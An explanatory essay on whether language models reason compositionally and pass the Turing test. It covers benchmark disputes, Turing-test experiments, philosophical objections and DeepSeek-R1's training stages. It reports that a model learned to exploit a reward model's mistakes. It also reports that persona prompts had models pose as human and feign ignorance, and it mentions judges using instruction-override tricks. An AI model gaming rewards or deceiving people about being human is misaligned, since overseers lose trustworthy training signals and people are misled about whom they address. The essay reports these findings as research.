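A model can do well on nested strings and still fail to use a familiar word in a new way. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this by training recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks got over 99% of new commands right when the researchers chose the training examples at random. A child who learns a new verb can do it twice, but the networks got only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" right when the training examples included "jump" only by itself,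 alongside many longer commands with other verbs.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni presented a successful experiment as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They used a standard transformer but changed the training, training it on one small invented language after another so that it couldn't rely on what a word had meant before. Each problem gave a few examples and then asked for something new. For example, "dax" might mean a red disc, "dax blicket" three red discs, "fep" a blue disc, and "fep blicket" three blue discs. If "kiki" means a green disc, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green discs. People got about 80% of similar problems right, and the network did about as well.

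Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the network and were not convinced. All its training languages had exactly four words for colours and three for operations. An operation never produced more than eight discs, so training could include a rule like "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". The network struggled with rules only slightly outside its training and was inconsistent on many problems like those it had trained on. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also concludes that networks still lack human-like compositionality.

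Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even perfect answers would not have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. They imagine a language with only four sentences. A list of all four would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why the language has exactly those four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations.

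The Turing test measures behaviour, so the failures on new rules are more serious than the missing explanation. But this network had learned only small languages about coloured discs. A model trained on web text is exposed to a much wider variety of rules and might learn something more general.

### Variables inside a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables inside Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They gave it two complete examples of a pattern and part of another, such as "river lamp river", "seven moss seven" and "oak tin". The right continuation is "oak", because the pattern is ABA; other problems used ABB. The words were random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. It was right 95% of the time.

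The researchers found three kinds of attention head that seemed to work in sequence. Early-layer heads compared the words within each example and marked each one as an A or a B according to its role, without keeping the word itself. Middle-layer heads used these roles to predict whether an A or a B should come next. Later-layer heads then found the word that currently filled that role, similar to how a computer program looks up the value of a variable.

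To check that these heads represented roles rather than words, the team used pairs of problems that had the same answer for different reasons. In an ABA problem, "oak tin" leads to "oak" because the first word repeats. In an ABB problem, "tin oak" leads to "oak" because the second word repeats. The team then copied the output of particular heads from the ABB problem into the ABA one. If those heads carried the word "oak", nothing should change. If they carried the instruction to repeat the second word, the model should move towards "tin". Copying from the early and middle heads did move the model towards "tin". In a separate test, copying from the later heads affected the choice of word instead.

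This is the best evidence so far that a text predictor can learn something like variables, because it shows what the heads do as well as what information they hold. Yang and colleagues suggest that it could settle the long dispute between symbolic and neural network accounts of thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn might reply that it proves their point, since the network was processing symbols. Both could be right. But ABA is a very simple pattern with no nesting, so this result gives little evidence about whether the same model could keep track of a long proof.

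### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models, language models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution is a nested plan. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

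Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and reasoning models did better on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, both failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was nearly perfect with five discs and failed with ten. As the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room to write more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple team concluded that such models have a basic limit in exact, step-by-step computation.

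A widely read reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections. The largest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write down. Some versions of another puzzle, about pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat, had no solution, and the researchers had marked the models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one.

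The objection about the river puzzle is decisive. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from July 2025, found that models could solve versions with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. The objection that models ran out of space is weaker. Even at ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi with ten discs would need only about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000-token limit the Apple team set for Claude. The replication also found that models had trouble at around eight discs even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time.

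Some of the collapse would happen to any solver that makes occasional slips. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the answer, it will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% of the time with ten, and practically never with 15. The score can fall sharply while the skill at each move stays the same. But this can't explain why the chains of thought got shorter, or why having the method didn't help more.

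*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, from November 2025, describes a system designed to correct such slips. It completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system gave fresh copies of a language model the method and the current position, and had them vote on the answer. A model working alone would need to make fewer than one mistake in about 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing without an error. The result shows that unreliable steps can produce a reliable calculation, but people divided the task into steps and chose the method.

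### What the mathematics results add

Reasoning models have done well at difficult mathematics, which suggests they can do more than imitate familiar patterns for a few steps. A month after the Apple paper appeared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The year before, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for DeepMind's entry.

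Progress on research-level problems was even faster. In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with 50 problems meant to be difficult even for specialists. The best model at the time solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it is now too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

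These results rule out the broadest reading of the Apple paper, that language models can't carry out long chains of reasoning at all. They fit well with the theory, since a model that can write thousands of tokens of intermediate steps isn't limited to what it can compute in one pass.

FrontierMath results are weaker evidence about reliability. Even a perfect score on 43 problems would be statistically compatible with failing nearly 7% of similar ones. Only the final answer is marked, so a model can get full credit even if its working contains a mistake. Someone solving a math problem can also abandon a bad idea and start again, whereas a Tower of Hanoi solution fails if a single move is wrong. Anyone relying on a model for a long calculation would still want to check each step, or have the model write a program to do it.

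Epoch's June 2026 corrections addressed errors in 42% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, so people with time to check their work also make mistakes in mathematics at this level.

### Does anyone need to build the hierarchy in?

Some researchers still thought a better design would help. In June 2025 the company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has two connected networks. One updates slowly and is supposed to plan, while the other updates quickly and handles details. The company compared this to how different parts of the brain work at different speeds. The model has only 27 million parameters and did not learn from text. It scored about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. This was remarkable for such a small model, and many people credited the hierarchy.

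ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, analyzed the model in August 2025. It first confirmed a score of 32% on puzzles it keeps hidden. It then replaced the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, and the score changed by only about five percentage points. The model's repeated refinement of its own answer, a less advertised feature, mattered much more. Feeding the answer back in just once added 13 points. Much of the rest came from training on altered copies of the example grids from the test puzzles.

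In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung dropped the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, scored about 45% on the same benchmark. So the gains in these models came from repetition and hardly at all from hierarchy. This fits the theory of written steps, although these models keep their intermediate results as numbers instead of writing them out.

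*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), a follow-up to the study of Llama, describes a more direct test for text predictors, in which networks were trained from scratch on patterns similar to ABA and ABB. Networks trained on a small vocabulary and few rules first relied on simple statistics about which items occurred, and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. Building a preference for these mechanisms into the network's design did not affect whether they appeared.

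## Have text-trained systems passed the Turing test, and what does a pass show?

The Turing test relies on a judge's opinion about which of two players is human. Language models have passed it in several experiments and failed it in others. The results depend on the model, its instructions on how to behave, and the judges' questions.

### Chatbots before language models

The first well-known conversational program was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966. Its most famous script imitates a psychotherapist. The program looks for a keyword in what the user typed, such as "I am", and rearranges the rest of the sentence by a fixed rule. "I am worried about my exam" might become "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If ELIZA finds no keyword, it uses a stock phrase like "Please go on". It has no information about exams or worry, but some users treated it as though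 it understood them. Researchers now call this tendency to see human qualities in simple programs the ELIZA effect.

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot et al., 2025) describes the attempts that followed. In 1972, doctors read transcripts of conversations with people and with Parry, a program that imitated a paranoid person, and struggled to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize, a regular contest held from 1991 to 2019, rewarded the most humanlike program. In the early contests, each player chose a single topic and the judges had to stick to it when questioning that player, which removed most of the test's breadth.

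In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges a reason to forgive its odd English and the gaps in its knowledge. The organisers relied on Turing's 1950 forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not Turing's rule for passing. In 1952 Turing said a real pass was at least 100 years away.

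*Who are you?* also describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, and in 60% of those where the partner was a machine. But a judge who talks to only one player can compare that player only with a general idea of how people talk, and some judges tend to answer "human" whatever the player writes. Turing's three-player game avoids both problems because the judge compares two players and knows that exactly one is a machine.

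### Three players and five minutes

Jones and Bergen ran the three-player game with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, because instant replies would have given it away. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages per conversation.

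The main contestants were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B. Each took the test with two prompts, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The basic prompt instructed the model to convince the judge in a Turing test that it was human, and included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also gave the model a character to play, a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this character and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

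The game also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the basic prompt, and ELIZA, to check that the judges could spot a machine. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge took it for the human.

| Machine | Prompt | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
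| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The students judged more accurately than the Prolific workers against every machine. They shared a campus with the human player, so they could ask about lunch spots or the latest slang. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. But they did better with almost every kind of question, so their choice of questions can't explain the whole difference. Age, knowledge of language models and frequent use of chatbots had no consistent effect on accuracy across the two groups.

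### Why half is the pass mark

A judge who cannot tell the players apart will take the machine for the human about half the time, so a win rate of 50% is a tie. Turing's own standard was how often judges go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman. Temtsin and colleagues also ran that game, which is unusual, and their judges identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), not significantly different from half. A pass mark of 50% therefore seems a fair substitute for Turing's.

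Bored judges who guessed would also produce a tie, so the experiment included ELIZA as a check. The judges picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. A tie can also come from having too few games to detect a difference. The students picked LLaMA as the human 45% of the time, which is a pass by Jones and Bergen's standard, but they played only 108 games, so the true rate could be below 40%.

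GPT-4.5's 73% win rate does not have these weaknesses. If the judges had been guessing, there is a 95% chance that its win rate over 254 games would have fallen between about 44% and 56%. The judges must therefore have noticed some difference between GPT-4.5 and the human players, and usually took it as a sign that the model was the human.

Strictly speaking, this means that GPT-4.5 and the human players were distinguishable. A judge who always identified the player that seemed less human as the human would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and that a machine can be better than most people at seeming human, just as it might be better at writing poems. They add that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

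### Fifteen minutes

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games of exactly 15 minutes. 205 Prolific workers played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. Again, both language models passed, and GPT-5's win rate was just above what guessing would explain.

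The extra time may have helped the judges a little. In five-minute games on Prolific, LLaMA had won 65% with the same kind of prompt, and ELIZA had won 27%. Both rates were about ten points lower in the longer games, though either drop alone could be due to chance. GPT-5's 59% was also lower than GPT-4.5's 76%, but that difference is harder to interpret because both the model and the length of the game changed.

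### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand got almost the opposite result. Their judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the machine in 36 of 37 games. Temtsin's team had tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone before them, and they concluded that earlier claims of a pass were unsupported.

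The judges came to the university and sat in a separate room from the human player. They practised on a dummy chatbot first, and they could talk for as long as they liked. Games against the machine averaged 14 minutes. Games in which judges had to tell a man from a woman averaged 24 minutes, which suggests that they found the machine easier to identify. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games against the machine, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines.

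In Temtsin and colleagues' data, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right, so the data do not support their claim that the five-minute limit explains the earlier passes. Jones and Bergen's models also passed in 15-minute games, which were slightly longer than the average game in New Zealand.

The model and its instructions are a better explanation. The prompt instructed GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical mistakes, but also to "answer in formal language for up to two sentences", which few students do when they chat. In Jones and Bergen's study, GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, also lost 79% of its games when it had no persona. The two experiments therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Judges usually caught the older models without a casual persona and failed to catch newer ones that had one.

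Temtsin and colleagues have a fair complaint about the persona. They compare an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's prompt to Eugene Goostman, whose character also lowered the judges' expectations, and suggest that this kind of engineering may be the reason for the pass. If a researcher has to work out how a convincing person would behave, the researcher deserves some of the credit for the imitation.

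### A persona that the model wrote itself

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed most of the researcher's help by describing their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asking it to suggest a prompt. The model wrote one for a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35, with incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional inconsistency. Jones and Bergen had concluded that even strong models could not easily work out for themselves what would make them seem human, but this newer model apparently could.

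The games were in Finnish, and Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. But in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

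Colloquial language misled the judges more than anything else. In 23 assessments, they took it as a sign that the writer was human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times, because the model had usually written the colloquial answer.

The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than Jones and Bergen's, but each participant was also answering somebody else's questions during that time, and an average judge asked only about five. The software also made the test easier for the model by telling it how long the human's answer was, so that it could match the length. With only 36 games, the result is compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time over many more games.

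### Machines as judges

A judge may fail to spot the machine because its text contains nothing that sets it apart, or because the judge misses the clues that are there. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these two explanations by using both people and language models as judges. They collected answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Each judge saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same story and had to say which was which.

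Zhao and colleagues measured how well more than 3,800 people could tell AI answers from human ones, on a scale where 0 means guessing. People scored 0.77 when they had to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human one. The scores with the older GPT-4 had been 1.36 and 1.10, so the newer model was harder to detect. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks as the judge. A simple statistical formula that used features such as typos, punctuation and length separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy.

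The text therefore contained clues that people mostly missed, which weakens the claim that a pass shows machine and human text to be the same. But people judged single written answers and could not ask follow-up questions. Typing errors were among the best clues, and they would be much less useful if a persona prompt asked for errors.

Researchers at Université Paris Cité, whose study appeared in October 2026, got a very different result when they used machines as judges. *When machines judge humanness* describes 238 tests in which one of seven language models put up to ten questions to a hidden player, either one of 20 human volunteers or another model. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten*, a Hungarian news report on the study, the judges caught three of the 49 machines that had only minimal instructions and none of those that had a detailed persona.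 They recognised the human in 123 of 140 tests.

Those judges took the hidden player for a person about nine times out of ten, whether it was a person or a machine, so their verdicts give almost no information about how human the machines seemed. Zhao and colleagues' judges could not answer "person" every time, because each pair contained exactly one machine. The Paris judges were models from the spring and summer of 2025, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is also weak evidence about what current models would detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) offers a fairer comparison for newer models, using 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games.

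Judges who read a finished conversation are at a disadvantage because they cannot choose the questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), both the models and the people that judged from transcripts were less accurate than the judges who had held the conversations.

### Experts, long interviews and a bet

A skilled judge with plenty of time should be harder to fool than a student with five minutes. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, letting them practise with feedback, and running games that last for hours. In their data, judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or used standard tricks for getting round a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) used group chats among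 17 people and 19 models, in which everyone was both player and judge. Participants still sometimes took models for people.

The best-known harder test is the subject of a $20,000 bet (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

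*A wager on the Turing test* sets out the rules. A committee appoints three human judges and three human players whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three people by text message for two hours each, so one trial includes 24 hours of interviews. There must be at least three trials. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human and ranks all four by how human they seemed. The computer passes if at least two of the three judges decide it is human and its median rank is at least as good as that of two of the three people.

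This test is much harder than any that language models have passed so far. Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games, and the judge can give the computer their full attention. A model would have to stay consistent with what it said an hour earlier about its job or its sister. Because of the ranking, a model that seemed convincingly human could still fail if the people seemed more so.

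The two men also disagreed about how a machine might learn to pass. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected reverse-engineering of the human brain to make a pass possible. Kapor thought that people learn mainly from experience and that most of what they know is never written down, so no amount of reading would give a machine what it needed. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) he stressed that the judges would see nothing but text. If a language model passes before the deadline, Kurzweil will win the bet, but by a different method from the one he emphasised, and Kapor will have been wrong about what a machine can learn by reading.

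The bet is still open. Kurzweil did not claim victory after the announcement about Eugene Goostman and expected many dubious claims before a real pass. The games that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 won do not meet the bet's conditions either. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a machine passing the bet's test before 2030 at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

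### Block's table of conversations

Philosophers have asked whether even a perfect score would show that a machine was intelligent. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would pass without doing any thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. When the judge types something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because they had done all the thinking when they wrote the list.

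The usual reply is that nobody could build the table. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judge typically sent about four of the eight messages. Suppose each was 50 characters long and carried about one bit per character, which is within the range Shannon found for English. There are then around 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, likely sequences of messages from the judge, and the table needs a reply for each. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A 15-minute game, with 11 messages from the judge, would need about 10¹⁶⁵ entries.

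Block knew his machine was impossible in practice, but his point was about what "intelligence" means. If a machine could in principle behave perfectly and still be stupid, then intelligence must depend partly on how a machine produces its behaviour. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by the Turing test, but it does little to weaken a pass as evidence about a real machine. LLaMA-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters, so it can't have stored a separate reply to everything a judge might say, and it has to work out most of its replies from something more compact than a list.

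The compact method could still be either a rich model of people and the world or a large collection of rules of thumb that is good enough for small talk. Rules of thumb are less likely to be enough in a longer and more varied conversation, which is another reason the judges' questions matter.

### Searle's room

John Searle argued in 1980, with his Chinese room thought experiment, that a machine could converse perfectly and still understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. The instructions tell him which symbols to copy out in response to the ones he receives, and he passes back answers that a Chinese speaker would find natural. He does everything a computer running a program does, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be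 enough for understanding.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and a single brain cell doesn't understand Chinese either. The understanding, if there is any, belongs to the man, book and notes together. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that if he is asked in Chinese whether he understands, the answer is yes, and it comes from a process with its own opinions and memories, which hardly interact with his. Searle's own failure to understand Chinese therefore does not show that nothing in him understands it.

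The dispute depends on what understanding is, and a Turing test cannot settle it, because both sides expect the room to give the same answers. The objection matters less to whether reading can lead to human-level AI, because a room that could answer any question in Chinese as well as an expert could do an expert's written work, whether or not anything in it understood Chinese.

Searle's argument also gives no reason to prefer copying the brain. He imagined a man using water pipes and valves to run a program that simulates the neurons of a Chinese speaker. He thought the man and the pipes wouldn't understand Chinese either. If he was right, a brain emulation on a computer would lack understanding, just as a language model would.

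Segersven and Henttonen respond to both Searle and Block on more practical grounds, arguing that people who call a pass mere mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. They cite decades of imitation games between human groups, in which outsiders usually need long contact with a community before they can pass as members. This is a good reason to treat a pass as a sign of social skill, but it does not address Searle's claim about understanding.

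### French's seagulls

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French objected that the test measures how human a machine is, and that intelligence is much broader. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that something can fly if their judges cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats fail this test, although they can fly.

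French thought a judge could exploit associations that people pick up without noticing. The judge might ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a breakfast cereal, or how well the surname "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star. Most people think both names are terrible, but few could say exactly why. A judge could put many such questions to ordinary people beforehand and then see which player's answers were closer to theirs. French argued that only a machine that had lived in the world as people do would answer as they do.

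French was probably too pessimistic about what text contains. People leave traces of these associations throughout their writing, in product names, jokes and insults, and language models learn from them. In 2012, French asked whether large stores of data might allow a computer without a body to answer such questions. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the judges' least effective strategies, probably because people have written so much about experiences like falling in love and feeling the wind on their faces.

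But some kinds of experience may be harder to learn from text. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test in which a model had to pass as a rock climber. It knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Zhao and colleagues' statistical formula suggests that a judge who compared answers with a large sample from real people, as French proposed, could do much better than one who relied on impressions.

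French's point about what the test measures has held up better than his forecast. The judges in Finland wrongly took a command of casual Finnish as a sign of a human, and the judges in San Diego considered whether somebody sounded like a student. Intelligence and knowing which words are in fashion both help a system pass these checks.

### Knowing too much

Jones and Bergen's judges could ask about anything, but in 61% of games they made small talk about topics like the other player's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by the other player's style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, or by how smoothly the conversation had gone.

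A pass in these games is therefore good evidence of skill in casual conversation but very weak evidence of skill in chemistry, law or planning. The shortcut's first premise, that conversation can probe almost any intellectual ability, may still be true, since these judges did not probe much.

The persona prompt shows even more clearly that seeming human and being capable are different things. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes its instructions to type mostly in lower case, misspell words as if in a hurry, and never use a full sentence where a word or two would do. The article adds that the model also had to be bad at maths and know little.

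GPT-4.5's win rate was 36% without these instructions and 73% with them. Its parameters were the same in both cases, so the higher score came from a change in which abilities it displayed and required no new ones. Similarly, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA with the basic prompt, even though it can write programs and translate between dozens of languages. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

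One of the most reliable reasons for judging a player to be human was that the player did not know something. A player who can name the capital of Burkina Faso, give the boiling point of tungsten and write a limerick in Latin is almost certainly the machine. To pass, a model has to predict which questions an ordinary person could not answer and withhold those answers. Turing's imaginary player hid its ability in the same way when it took thirty seconds to get a sum wrong.

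Jones and Bergen deny that this makes the pass a mere trick. Every program needs instructions of some kind, and a language model without any would admit to being an AI. Bad spelling can stop a judge from ruling a player out, but in a three-player game the machine also has to seem more human than a real person who is trying to win. Adding typing errors to ELIZA would not be enough, because the machine has to grasp what the judge means, what a joke is for and what a 19-year-old would say next.

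This seems right, and it means that passing requires considerable ability but doesn't measure how much a model has. A model far more capable than any person could still fail by answering too well. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 on most tests of ability, but it had a lower win rate with the same persona. The longer games may explain some or all of that difference.

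## What had to be added to reading, and what is still missing?

The models that passed the Turing test, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.1-405B, had all gone through post-training after learning from text. If post-training only makes usable what a model already learned from reading, then human writing contains about as much as the shortcut assumes. If it creates new abilities, then the machine needed practice as well as reading.

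### From text predictor to assistant

The simplest addition is a set of instruction examples, which are requests paired with good answers. The model trains on them as it trained on web pages, by predicting the next token. Afterwards it usually answers a question instead of continuing the text. These examples mostly change how the model responds, because even a million of them contain very little information compared with the web.

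Developers then usually add human ratings. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model almost certainly knew less about the world, but it was better at giving people what they had asked for.

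Ratings are slow to collect, and a confident wrong answer may please a rater. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead, by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program on test cases. A model can then be trained on hundreds of thousands of problems without anyone reading its attempts.

Most leading models also take in images, and some take in sound. Software cuts a picture into small patches or a recording into short slices, and an encoder network turns each piece into a list of numbers that the transformer can process alongside text. These inputs give the model some of the grounding that text lacks, so it no longer relies on text alone.

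Adding tools takes fewer resources. The model writes a request for a web search or a calculation, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A model with a calculator doesn't have to be good at multiplication as long as it recognises when to multiply.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

Companies rarely publish scores for each stage of training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek did so for its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It did not deliberately include text written by other models, although some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

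In their first experiment, the researchers skipped both examples and ratings. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not. (A second reward, for keeping the working separate from the answer, is left out here.) The training method compares each answer's reward, rᵢ, with those of the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

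If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Its written reasoning became much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps, often after writing "wait". But the reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages, starting with readable examples.

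| Model | Latest addition | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Preferred answers (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without examples | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
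| R1 | Reinforcement learning on both checkable answers and preferences | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The first round of reinforcement learning after the examples added 15 points on the AIME but almost nothing on following instructions. The final round, by contrast, added 25 points on AlpacaEval and less than two on the AIME. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences in AIME scores mean little.

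Even the ratings came from a model rather than directly from people. DeepSeek-V3, an assistant built from the same base model, compared pairs of answers, and the researchers kept 66,000 clear preferences to train the reward model. They used its scores only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps, because with more steps the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

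Comparing R1 with V3 gives another before-and-after test of practice at reasoning, since V3 had also been trained with examples and reinforcement learning but had much less of that practice. The practice helped most where a program could check the answer. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against V3's 39.2%, and beat 96.3% of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces against V3's 58.7%. On short factual questions R1 led by only 30.1% to 24.9%, and it was slightly worse than V3 at following instructions.

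Turing's remark about learning only from rewards helps us estimate roughly how much this practice could have taught. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so all the verdicts together carried less than a megabyte, while the text the base model had read would fill tens of terabytes. The rewards can't have supplied the mathematics, because they could only select among what the model itself wrote. Selection can still teach a learner a great deal, as programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves have shown.

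### Does practice create ability or draw it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this kind of training only makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving both many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

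pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

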